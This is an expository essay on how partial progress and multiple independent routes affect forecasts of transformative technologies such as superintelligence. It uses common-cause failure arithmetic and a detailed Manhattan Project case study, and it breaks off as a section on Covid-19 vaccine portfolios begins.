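# How partial progress and parallel routes affect the trajectory of transformative technologies

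## What is claimed, and the arithmetic behind it

A transformative technology changes how a whole society lives and works, as steam power and electricity did. Anyone who forecasts such a technology has to decide what counts as progress toward it and how likely that progress is to stall. Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on two claims. The first is that observers should judge progress by accumulated small gains rather than wait for a single decisive breakthrough. The second is that progress is less likely to stall when there are several independent routes to a goal, since a dead end on one leaves the others open.

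Both claims also apply outside AI. A firm that improves its product a little every year relies on the first, and an engineer who installs a spare pump relies on the second. Both claims hold only under certain conditions, and school arithmetic is enough to find most of them.

A *route* is a distinct technical approach that could reach the goal, or bring it nearer, without the others. *Partial progress* is a measurable gain that falls short of the goal. It may be useful in itself, like a drug that helps some patients, or useless until the rest arrives. A route is *blocked* if it makes no further progress over some period, say a decade. A *stall* is a period of years in which every route is blocked. A field can avoid a stall by making some progress every year and still be a century from the goal.

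Most of the current interest in these claims comes from the goal of *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. Some definitions also require it to outperform large groups of experts. *Human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) uses a stricter definition, which requires AGI to reach at least human level in every cognitive domain. The paper adds that such a system would already be superhuman in many domains, because it would keep a computer's speed and memory. *Recursive improvement* means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems.

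### Vinge's four means and Bostrom's five paths

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early version of the many-routes argument in a parenthetical remark in *Technological Singularity*. He predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that the existence of several means of doing so was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". He listed four: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so close that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent, and biology might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

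Vinge's next remark, that the first three means all depend on better computer hardware, weakens the point considerably. He was not worried about hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But later in the essay he wrote that if the event never came, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Three of the four routes would then stop together. Vinge never connected the two passages, and so continued to treat the four means as separate.

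The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in chapter 2 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer); the enhancement of biological cognition, above all by genetic selection; brain–computer interfaces; and better networks and organisations. He concluded that having several paths makes superintelligence more likely to arrive eventually, because a dead end on one would not halt progress on the others. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, gives only two premises for the conclusion that superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility. They are that alternative paths exist and that intelligent systems can improve themselves further.

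Bostrom's assessments leave fewer than five routes, though. He thought brain–computer interfaces were an unlikely source of superintelligence, expected biological enhancement to produce relatively weak forms of it at best, and saw better organisations mostly as a help to other work. In *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a diagram of the book's argument, only AI and brain emulation lead to full superintelligence, with arrows running into them from biological enhancement and organisations.

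An online reading group worked through the book in 2014. Its post *SRG 4* ended a recap with the claim that several paths make arrival likely, then invited disagreement. One commenter replied, "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." Removing a path or two weakens the argument somewhat, but if the paths are not independent, it can lose nearly all its force, as the calculations below show.

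Even so, the argument is still used. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* leaves the question in its title open, but argues that if large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not enough, some other approach may succeed soon anyway.

The claim about small gains comes from more scattered sources. Bostrom relied on it when discussing brain emulation. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he said that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies but no new deep theoretical breakthrough, and in the book he treated this as a strong case that the path will eventually succeed. A participant in an earlier session, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, held the more general view that technology nearly always advances smoothly, and was puzzled that so many people expected a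 sudden jump on both of the main routes to superintelligence.

### Independent routes and shared obstacles

Suppose each of four routes has a 70% chance of being blocked over the next decade. If the routes are independent, meaning that news about one carries no information about the others, the risk of a stall, in which all four are blocked, is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With eight routes, the risk falls to about 6%. In general, *n* independent routes, each blocked with probability *q*, stall together with probability *q*ⁿ, so anyone able to pursue more routes can make the risk as low as they like.

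The same formula applies to backup copies. *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, a paper on how information or a mind might outlast random accidents, calculates the chance of losing all N copies in a given period as the chance of losing one, raised to the power N. The formula requires the copies' fates to be independent, which the paper calls "in practice a very hard problem".

A *common cause* is one obstacle or shortage that blocks several routes at once, such as a missing material, a ban, a funding crisis or a physical limit. Suppose a common cause blocks all four routes with probability 0.4, and that otherwise each route is blocked independently with probability 0.5. Each route is still blocked with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so someone studying a single route would notice no difference. But the risk of a stall rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁴, or about 44%. Doubling the number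 of routes to eight lowers it only to about 40%.

Write *c* for the chance of the common cause and *b* for the chance that a route is blocked without it. Then

risk of a stall = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*ⁿ

and extra routes act only on the second term. No number of them can bring the risk below *c*. With every single route held at a 70% chance of being blocked, the risk of a stall depends on how much of that 70% the routes share:

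| Chance of the common cause | One route | Four routes | Eight routes | Sixteen routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 7% | 70% | 27% | 11% | 7% |
| 40% | 70% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A modest common cause of failure has little effect on the risk that every route fails when there are four routes, but with sixteen it raises that risk from 0.3% to 7%.

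Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem for half a century because it determines how much a second sensor or a spare pump helps. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the most widely used model to K. N. Fleming, who in 1975 split a component's failure rate into an independent part and a shared part, and called the shared fraction β (beta). Even a small β removes most of the benefit of adding many redundant components. If ten components each fail with probability 0.01 and are independent, the probability that they all fail together is 10⁻²⁰. If β is 1%, that probability is about 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times higher.

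In the four-route example β is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or 57%. That is far above what engineers assume for equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, produces values between 0.5% and 10%. But 57% is not obviously implausible for rival research programmes, which may draw on the same funders, suppliers, graduates and textbooks, and which nobody is in charge of keeping apart. Engineers can reduce what Rausand and Lundteigen call coupling factors, the properties that expose several items to the same cause, for example by putting two sensors in different places and building them from different hardware.

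There is little hope of measuring the common-cause share accurately. Even for machinery, the failure rate of a single component is usually well known but the common-cause share is hardly known, which is the problem that motivates *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). Machines at least fail often enough for someone to count the failures, whereas routes to a technology that has never existed do not. The 40% above is therefore an illustration, as any other figure would be, but the shape of the formula, including its floor, holds even though the right value is unknown.

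The routes' separate chances of failing put only loose limits on the risk of a stall. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents without assuming independence, proves that the chance of two redundant paths both failing equals the product of their separate chances plus the covariance, a measure of how far the failures tend to coincide. For two of the routes above, the product is 0.49 and the covariance is 0.06, so the chance that both fail is 0.55. The paper also gives the widest limits on how often several events can happen together when only their separate chances are known. For four routes that each have a 70% chance of failing, those limits put the risk of a stall anywhere from 0 to 70%, so the extra routes could remove the risk entirely or give no protection at all. The limits are the same for eight routes.

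The lower end of that range is possible, but it would require trouble on one route to make success on another more likely. This may happen when money and staff leave a failing approach for a working one. A cause that affects all the routes alike has the opposite effect, and the forecaster has to judge which effect is larger.

Dependence can also come from the forecaster's own uncertainty, even when the routes share no obstacle. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how hard the whole problem is, and thinks it equally likely that each route has a 90% chance of being blocked or that each has a 50% chance. The average is 70%, as before. Even if the routes are independent once the difficulty is known, the chance that all four are blocked is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴, which is 36%. With eight routes it is 22%, compared with 6% when each route was assumed to have an independent 70% chance of being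 blocked. Anyone who is unsure how hard a field is should therefore treat its routes as correlated, even after checking that they share no parts.

If routes fail independently, the fourth route still has a 30% chance after three are blocked. In the common-cause example, three blocked routes raise the probability that the common cause is present from 40% to 84%, and the probability that the fourth route is blocked from 70% to 92%. The fourth route is therefore least likely to work when it is the only one left. If even one route keeps moving, however, the common cause must be absent, because by assumption it blocks every route. The chance that any other given route is blocked then falls from 70% to 50%. This connects the two claims, since partial progress on one route can improve the prospects of routes that have made none.

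The same numbers can be applied to Vinge's list. Suppose the 40% common cause is a halt in hardware that blocks only the three means that need hardware, while biology has an independent 70% chance of being blocked. The risk of a stall is then 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5³), or 33%, compared with 24% for four independent routes and 40% for eight routes that all need hardware. One route outside the shared risk lowers the chance of a stall more than four extra routes inside it, even though that one route is likely to be blocked.

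### Easy steps and hard steps

Small gains along a single route call for a different calculation, because every step must succeed. Suppose a route has three steps, with chances of success of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2. The team starts with an 18% chance of reaching the goal. Completing the two easy steps first raises that chance only to 20%, even though the team has then passed two-thirds of the milestones. Completing the hard step first raises it to 90%, with two steps still to go.

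When the steps are independent, as these figures assume, passing a step divides the route's chance of success by the chance that step had. Passing a step that had a 95% chance multiplies the route's chance by about 1.05, while passing one that had a 20% chance multiplies it by five. A count of milestones doesn't show this difference, because it ignores how likely each one was to fail.

With these numbers, passing the easy steps cannot raise the route's chance much, even if the steps are not independent. It is reasonable to suppose that a team that does well on the easy steps has a talent it will bring to the hard one. But both easy steps succeed at least 90% of the time, however the steps are related, and the hard step succeeds only 20% of the time. Because success on the easy steps was already expected, passing both could raise the route's chance to 22% at most, even if the hard step never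 succeeded without them.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes explicit that correlation between failures is less harmful to a chain of steps than to a set of spare routes. If failures tend to coincide, multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent overstates the risk that some step in a chain will fail and understates the risk that all the sp

are routes will fail together. For the three steps here, the paper's bounds put the starting chance of success between 10% and 20%, compared with 18% if the steps are independent. Dependence between steps can shift the odds somewhat, but the hard step still caps them.

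The steps in a real project aren't labelled easy or hard. A team under pressure to show results has good reason to do the easy ones first, so outsiders see a steady run of milestones whether or not the hard part is possible. The remedy is to ask experts how likely each result is before it comes in, but few fields keep a record of such estimates.

Levin and Maas consider the same difficulty in terms of funding. They borrow the concept of a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into well-defined pieces that many people can work on at once. When the surface area is large, extra money speeds up progress. When it is small, a larger budget does little, because the field may need a sequence of theoretical advances from a few people, each depending on the last. Their example of misjudging this is the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the American military research agency.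 It spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what would now be called AGI, with only a primitive understanding of what the goal required.

Levin and Maas also consider the possibility that no clear roadmap to AGI ever appears. Capabilities keep improving until one keystone discovery, which takes few resources to apply, unlocks abilities latent in existing machines. The earlier gains would be real and necessary, but would barely help predict when AGI will arrive. Levin and Maas would find this path surprising, because comparable achievements such as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Large Hadron Collider all came about through large-scale engineering. This inference is weaker than it looks, since the examples are all megaprojects and a discovery that needed no such effort could not have been among them.

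### Alternatives, inputs and gates

The formula for a stall treats routes as alternatives, so that success on any one makes the others unnecessary. Many things people call routes don't relate to each other this way.

Some parallel routes are inputs to the same result, and their gains multiply. *Effective compute*, a common measure in AI, is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose computing power doubles each year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If computing power stops growing, that rate falls sharply, to threefold, but progress stops only if algorithms also stop improving. When gains add instead, each is limited by its share of the total. In a machine whose price is the sum of its parts, improving a component that makes up a tenth of the price can never save more than a tenth, so further savings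 eventually depend on the parts nobody has improved.

Others are gates, steps that every route must pass. If four copies of the three-step route have fully independent steps, the chance that at least one reaches the goal is 55%. If they share the hard step, so that it works for all or for none, the chance falls to 20%, only about two percentage points above the 18% for a single route. If they share one of the easy steps instead, the chance is 54%. How likely the shared step is to fail therefore matters more than which step it is. Two approaches that look alike can still be useful backups for each other if the steps they share are very likely to succeed.

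Most real programmes mix these arrangements, so the number of surviving routes is a poor guide to what is left. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, analyse a system of three components that runs as long as the third works, or the first and second both do. The components' lifetimes are random and independent, with the same distribution. Two components survive after any single failure, but the system's expected remaining life is 86% of the original if the first or second component failed, and 43% if the third did.

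Routes can also feed one another. Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to spill over into "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows elements from the brain without copying it faithfully, before emulation itself succeeded. He also thought that people with enhanced minds would make faster progress in computer science. If so, a route can matter without ever arriving. This supports a version of the many-routes argument that does not need alternatives at all, though it comes at a price. Routes that lend each other methods and people are likely to share their blind spots, and a contribution is wasted if the route that receives it is stuck at a gate the contribution cannot open. (How Bostrom's non-AI routes have fared since 2014 is a separate question.)

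Last, a technology's usefulness need not rise at the same rate as its performance. A *threshold* is a level of performance below which a technology does not do its job. The reading-group participant who thought progress was mostly smooth gave the example of an advanced civilisation that kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Years of getting better at picking the lock would yield no nanotechnology, and then one day a great deal. Brain emulation might be similar, since its builders would be copying a finished design. Below a threshold, partial progress can be real without appearing in any product. Crossing the threshold can look like a breakthrough even when performance has improved at a constant rate. A *discontinuity* is a jump in performance itself. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, so a jump equal to fifty years of progress on the old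 trend is a discontinuity of fifty years.

Seven cases can help test the two claims: the atomic bomb, the Covid-19 vaccines (where economists have asked how many routes were worth paying for), solar cells, fusion power, AI since 2012, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the remaining routes on Bostrom's list. They differ in whether partial results were useful before the technology was complete, what the routes shared, and whether progress stalled. Because the cases were chosen for contrast, they can show that a common cause or a hard last step decided the outcome in some cases, but not how often this happens. Estimating that requires studies that follow many technologies at once, including obscure ones, because famous technologies are mostly those for which some route worked.

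## The atomic bomb, 1942–1945: uncertain routes that were joined at the end

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of pursuing several routes at once. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, traces this use of the case to a 1959 paper by the economist Richard Nelson on how many designs a development programme should fund. Lenfle argues that the literature since then has missed that the project's leaders did not keep the routes parallel. The case also tests the claim about small gains, because nothing short of a working bomb was useful to the Army.

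Physicists knew of two materials that could sustain the nuclear chain reaction a bomb needed. One was uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which engineers would have to make in a nuclear reactor, and no reactor existed yet. Nobody knew how much of either material a bomb would take. When General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, asked the scientists how accurate their estimate was, they said it was good to within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

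### Five methods and no lasting favourite

The Department of Energy (2010) counts four candidate methods in the project by the spring of 1942. Three of them separated uranium. Gaseous diffusion passes uranium gas through a porous barrier, the centrifuge spins it, and electromagnetic separation bends a beam of charged uranium in a magnetic field. The fourth was the plutonium reactor. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct American wartime research, counted five. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* lists three uranium paths and two plutonium paths, so the extra one was a second plutonium path.

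Conant argued for backing all five methods in a letter to his superior, Vannevar Bush. He wrote that they looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might put six months or a year between them. Anyone who discarded two or three now "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". On 23 May the responsible committee, unable to pick the best method, recommended pursuing every one on its list as fast as possible. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) puts the expected cost at about $100 million for each of the five.

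Conant was worried about losing time rather than about every method failing, so his argument differs slightly from the one about stalls. Extra routes can save time even when all of them are certain to work eventually. Suppose each method's delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months, and the delays are independent. On average, a single method is then six months late, while the fastest of five is two months late.

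The favoured separation method kept changing. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* names gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge as the two likeliest methods in 1940, and according to Scherer the same two led in December 1941. In March 1942 Bush told President Roosevelt that electromagnetic separation might be a short cut. By the autumn that method was so far ahead that the committee considered relying on it alone, but Conant dissuaded it. Weeks later a review under Warren Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended building only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant disagreed, and the two sides compromised. In the late summer of 1943 the planners reversed the order again, reducing gaseous diffusion to a supporting role and doubling the electromagnetic plant. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous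 diffusion, had given up on it.

Gaseous diffusion was nevertheless the method that lasted. By late 1946, according to the Department of Energy, the diffusion plant could enrich uranium as highly as the electromagnetic plant.

A planner who backed only one route would have had trouble at almost any date. Of the two routes favoured in 1941, one failed within a year and the other was not ready until 1945. The route favoured in autumn 1942 never made enough material on its own.

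The leaders did drop some methods. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in October 1942. Parts of the test machine kept breaking under vibration, and in November the project's Military Policy Committee cancelled work on the centrifuge, though its supporters fought the decision long and bitterly. The method was blocked for the length of the war, which was the only period that mattered to Groves, but Scherer adds that it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. The planners also repeatedly passed over thermal diffusion, discussed below.

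### Summer 1944: a design without a material, a material without a design

Groves had taken the uranium methods from the laboratory to full-scale plants with no pilot stage. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, code-named Y-12, started up in the autumn of 1943 and broke down almost immediately. In December Groves shut down its first unit because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted out the magnets. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, had also warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated.

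K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, was also at Oak Ridge and in worse shape. It depended on a porous barrier that nobody could make well enough. The contractors had gone ahead with everything else, including what was then the world's largest steam-electric plant. Because they did the easier steps first, a visitor in early 1944 would have seen enormous progress, even though K-25 still could not work without an adequate barrier. It eventually cost $500 million, as much as planners in 1942 had expected to spend on all five methods together.

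Work on plutonium seemed to be going better. Los Alamos had two main bomb designs. Most of the staff worked on the simpler one, the gun, because they expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. A small group worked on implosion, a harder design, as a backup. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. Its rate of spontaneous fission, in which atoms split without outside help, was five times that of the tiny samples scientists had made earlier by another process. At that rate, the chain reaction in a gun would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements confirmed the problem, and on 17 July the leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

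Lenfle describes the result as a dead end. The uranium route had a bomb design but too little uranium, while the plutonium route had a promising supply of plutonium but no proven design. By then the project was spending $100 million a month.

"Dead end" may be slightly too strong for the uranium route. On 7 August Groves promised General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, so he evidently thought that route was late rather than blocked. But the Department of Energy judges that only the most optimistic people on the project would have agreed with him.

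Both uranium and plutonium were supposed to be used in the gun design. Plutonium was the project's most costly backup, and a single unfavorable measurement could have ruled it out entirely if Los Alamos had not also kept a backup for the gun. The pilot reactor's output was far too small for a weapon, but it was enough to reveal the problem months before the full-scale reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had produced anything. That left a year to act.

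### Reviving a method the project had rejected

Lenfle identifies three decisions that got the project out of trouble. One was to bring back thermal diffusion. According to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, the method works because lighter uranium tends to drift toward heat and heavier uranium away from it. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it since 1940, later for the Navy. The government's Uranium Committee passed it over in 1940, as did Bush in 1942.

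Reviewers reconsidered thermal diffusion in early 1943 and asked what it would take to make bomb-grade uranium by that method alone. They found that such a plant would need 600 days to reach steady operation and would deliver nothing before 1946. Eger Murphree, an engineer on the committee, suggested using thermal diffusion only for the first part of the enrichment, in place of the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant. The committee rejected this because it was looking for a method that could do all of the enrichment. The project adopted the same idea in 1944, more than a year after it was first suggested.

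Thermal diffusion survived because the Navy wanted enriched uranium for submarines. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research. In late 1943 he tried to refuse Abelson's laboratory the uranium compound it worked with. If Groves had controlled the Navy's budget, there would quite possibly have been no thermal diffusion work to revive. This route came closest to the independence that the many-routes argument assumes, because it had its own funder with its own reasons for continuing.

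In late April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves that the Navy's slightly enriched uranium could be fed into Y-12 until K-25 was working. Groves ordered 21 copies of Abelson's Philadelphia pilot plant and put them beside K-25's power station, which could supply the steam. His advisers had estimated that a somewhat smaller version would cost $3.5 million, a small sum for a project that spent about $2.2 billion in all. The new plant, S-50, began producing in the autumn, leaked through the winter and reached full operation in March 1945.

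### Running the plants in series

Once the leaders stopped asking each plant to finish the job, they could use one plant's product as the next one's raw material. At first S-50 fed Y-12 directly. When K-25 reached 1.1% enrichment in April 1945, more than S-50 could manage, all of S-50's output went to K-25 instead, and K-25 fed Y-12. The official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over the project after the war, gives these levels of uranium-235 for the completed chain:

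| Plant | Going in | Coming out | Concentration multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | 0.71% | 0.89% | 1.25 |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 0.89% | 23% | 26 |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | 23% | 89% | 3.9 |

The Nuclear Museum gives rounder figures of 1–2% after S-50 and about 20% after K-25. The three factors multiply to 125, which is the total enrichment from natural uranium to the material in the bomb.

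S-50's small enrichment could noticeably raise the next plant's output, although its contribution looks negligible in the table. Y-12 could process a roughly fixed quantity of uranium per day, however rich it was, so the uranium-235 it collected rose in proportion to the share in its feed. A kilogram of natural uranium contains 7.1 grams of uranium-235, and a kilogram of S-50's product contains 8.9 grams. Feeding Y-12 with S-50's product instead of natural uranium would therefore raise its output by about 25%, with no change to the plant. Oppenheimer had hoped for feed at 1% uranium-235, which by the same reasoning would raise output by 41%. In his letter to Groves, he predicted a gain of 30% or 40%.

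By the same calculation, most of the benefit came from K-25. Its product was 23% uranium-235, about 32 times the concentration in natural uranium. Y-12 might not have been able to turn all of that into 32 times the output, but the difference between 25% and a factor of 32 is too large for this to change the conclusion.

Sources disagree about how much joining the routes achieved. Lenfle writes that using thermal diffusion, and later gaseous diffusion, to feed Y-12 "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb". The Department of Energy estimates that the entire output of S-50, the thermal diffusion plant, brought forward the delivery of weapons-grade uranium by about a week. Both can be right if the saving came mainly from K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* says that it took all three plants to make enough uranium for the one uranium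 bomb of the war. Given the one-week estimate, this must mean enough by early August 1945.

Lenfle's chronology, in which the leaders treated the methods as competitors until the crisis of mid-1944 and combined them afterwards, also needs correction. The Department of Energy dates the decision to use K-25 as a feeder for Y-12 to the late summer of 1943, and describes it as part of Groves's new strategy of combining methods. During the crisis, the leaders added S-50 to a plan that was already a year old. If K-25 did most of the enrichment, then the most valuable connection in the chain came from scaling down a plant that was failing to meet its original goal, not from a sudden insight during the crisis.

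The plants could be joined because, as Lenfle points out, all three processes happened to produce uranium at different levels of enrichment, so the output of any of them could in principle go into another. The uranium and plutonium routes had no comparable link and stayed separate to the end. Lenfle slightly overstates how easily the processes could be combined when he adds that this required no changes to production. When K-25's expected enrichment fell, Y-12's engineers had to redesign and retool many of their tanks to accept its material.

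### Moving the staff to the backup

In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos within two weeks to concentrate on implosion. He could spare the staff because the uranium gun had become ordinary engineering. They joined a backup group that had been working on implosion for more than a year, and the mathematician John von Neumann had greatly improved the method's prospects in late 1943. If Los Alamos had begun work on implosion only after the plutonium gun failed, it would have been starting from nothing with a year to go.

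When Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun, he told Groves that the measurements were new and might prove wrong, so for a month the laboratory should be able to return to the gun without losing more than another month. The laboratory didn't need to go back. It settled the implosion design in early 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

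The plutonium route had one more narrow escape, thanks to spare capacity in the reactor rather than a parallel route. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within two days, because one of the products of fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had installed many extra fuel channels over the objections of scientists who thought this overcautious. Using them gave the reactor enough power to overcome the effect. A second route could not have solved the problem in the time available.

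### What joining gained and what it cost

None of the uranium plants' partial results had any military value alone. Uranium enriched to 0.89%, or even to 23%, was useless to Los Alamos. A strict count of progress toward a bomb would have given S-50 and K-25 a score of zero until the end of the war in Europe, and the committee rejected thermal diffusion in 1943 on more or less that basis. The gains became valuable once another plant could use them. This gives some support to the claim that small gains count, provided someone can say what later step will use them. K-25 and S-50 met that condition because a percentage point of enrichment meant the same thing in every plant. Fields whose routes produce different kinds of partial results lack such a common unit.

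Joining the uranium routes left the project with fewer spare ones, which complicates the many-routes claim. In 1943 the project had several possible sources of bomb-grade uranium. By the spring of 1945 it had one, a chain that ended in Y-12, the only plant that could enrich uranium to 89% during the war. Losing S-50 would have delayed the project by about a week, but losing Y-12 would have left it with uranium enriched to only 23% and no uranium bomb. The planners had given up spare routes to increase output, which was sensible when no route was sufficient alone. They could accept depending on Y-12 partly because plutonium remained a separate route to a bomb.

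The routes had never been very independent. They shared a budget and a pool of physicists, and the uranium plants competed for the same labour at Oak Ridge. S-50 ran on K-25's steam until K-25 needed it, and then Groves had to build another boiler house. The routes also depended on the same physics. If a bomb had needed ten times as much material as the scientists estimated, which their margin of error allowed, every route would have fallen behind, and adding more plants of the same size would not have prevented it. The warning from Los Alamos in July 1943 was a mild case of this problem. The worst cases did not happen, but the project's success is not evidence that they were unlikely.

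### How far the case carries

Few programmes can copy the Manhattan Project's conditions. Groves worked on the principle that time was worth more than money, and Roosevelt's support made the money nearly unlimited. When the Army couldn't get enough copper for the magnets at Y-12, it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. Shortages that would normally block several routes at once did not, because the state could take what it needed from the rest of the economy. Lenfle thinks that without the urgency, the leaders would probably have done more basic research before building anything, and the bomb would have taken years longer.

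Lenfle argues that wartime conditions don't limit his findings, because ample resources let the managers try many strategies and so gave scholars more to study. The case does show that managers can combine routes, revive them and move people between them, but it can't show how often this works or what it achieves on an ordinary budget.

Joining the plants also required someone with the authority to order it. Lenfle considers powerful central management indispensable, and Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the whole effort. Acquisition Talk, a blog about defence procurement, uses the Manhattan Project to defend overlapping programmes in today's armed services, such as those for hypersonic vehicles. The rankings of 1940 to 1944 support that argument while nobody knows which approach is best. The benefits of joining programmes are harder to reproduce among rival services,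 firms or countries, because nobody like Groves has authority over them all. Secrecy or patents may also keep them from learning that one group's disappointing product is what another group lacks. The Army and the Navy nearly missed such a connection between their own programmes.

The physics was also unusually well understood. By 1940 scientists had published the principal facts about fission, and calculations indicated that a bomb was possible in principle. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had a large budget too, but its researchers had no such understanding of their goal. Pursuing parallel routes is a good way to deal with uncertainty about which method will work, but it helps much less when researchers don't know what the problem is.

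Finally, people study the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. Lenfle chose it as the founding example in the literature and as a major breakthrough, and a programme that had spent $2 billion on several methods and produced nothing would probably not have become a founding example. This bias most affects stories about rescues, because a failed project may have tried the same things without anyone wanting to write about them. It has less effect on the record of how experts ranked the methods. They changed their minds about the best one at least four times before any plant had delivered enough uranium for a bomb, and they would have been just as wrong if the bomb had never worked.

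## Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–2021: how many routes to pay for

The Manhattan Project's leaders had enough money to back almost every method that looked promising, but planners with ordinary budgets have to decide how many routes are worth their cost. The economist Richard Nelson worked through that decision for a fighter aircraft in a 1961 article, and Scherer later extended the calculation. The Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of the calculation because economists published estimates of the vaccines' odds of success while the trials were still running.

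### Two prototypes for less than the price of one

In Nelson's example, an air force has several designs for a new fighter and can't tell which are good until it builds and flies prototypes. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

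With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. The same method gives the other figures:

| Strategy | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | 64% | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in sequence | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

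The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of being left with a poor design from 60% to 36%. A third costs more money than it saves, but it also saves another four months. Three prototypes are best if, as Nelson assumed, the air force would pay $1 million to save a month.

Nelson compared only strategies that run all the prototypes at once. Scherer added the last row, in which the air force builds one prototype at a time and stops at the first good design. This gives the same chance of a good design as building three at once. It takes 19 months longer but costs $10.4 million less, because the air force builds only about two of the three prototypes on average. Building all three at once is therefore better if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000.

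These figures assume that the designs are good or poor independently of one another. If they share an untested engine, they are more likely to both be poor. The chance of that is 36% when the designs are independent, and the second prototype stops reducing the expected cost once it reaches 40%, which takes a correlation of only about 0.17. If each month saved is worth $1 million, a planner can accept much more overlap between the designs, because the second prototype is worth building until that chance reaches 47.5%.

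Routes often overlap when one organisation runs them all. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, warned that parallel teams tend to follow the narrow line of thought their leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect objects re-entering the atmosphere. He similarly argued in 2011 that, in research with many possible payoffs, attempts aimed at the same place are more likely to lead to the same discovery, and that repeating a discovery adds nothing.

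The 1966 paper also gives a rule for when to add a route. If each route fails with probability *q* and success is worth *B*, the *n*th route is worth running as long as it costs less than

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *q*) × *B*

which is the chance that all the earlier routes fail and this one works, multiplied by the value of success. If success is worth 100 times the cost of a route, it pays to run six routes that each have a 50% chance, or fourteen that each have a 20% chance. Worse odds call for more routes, up to the point where a single route is no longer worth its cost. A larger prize also calls for more, but the number grows slowly. If success is worth 10,000 times the cost of a route instead of 100 times, the fourteen routes become thirty-five.

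### Operation Warp Speed's portfolio

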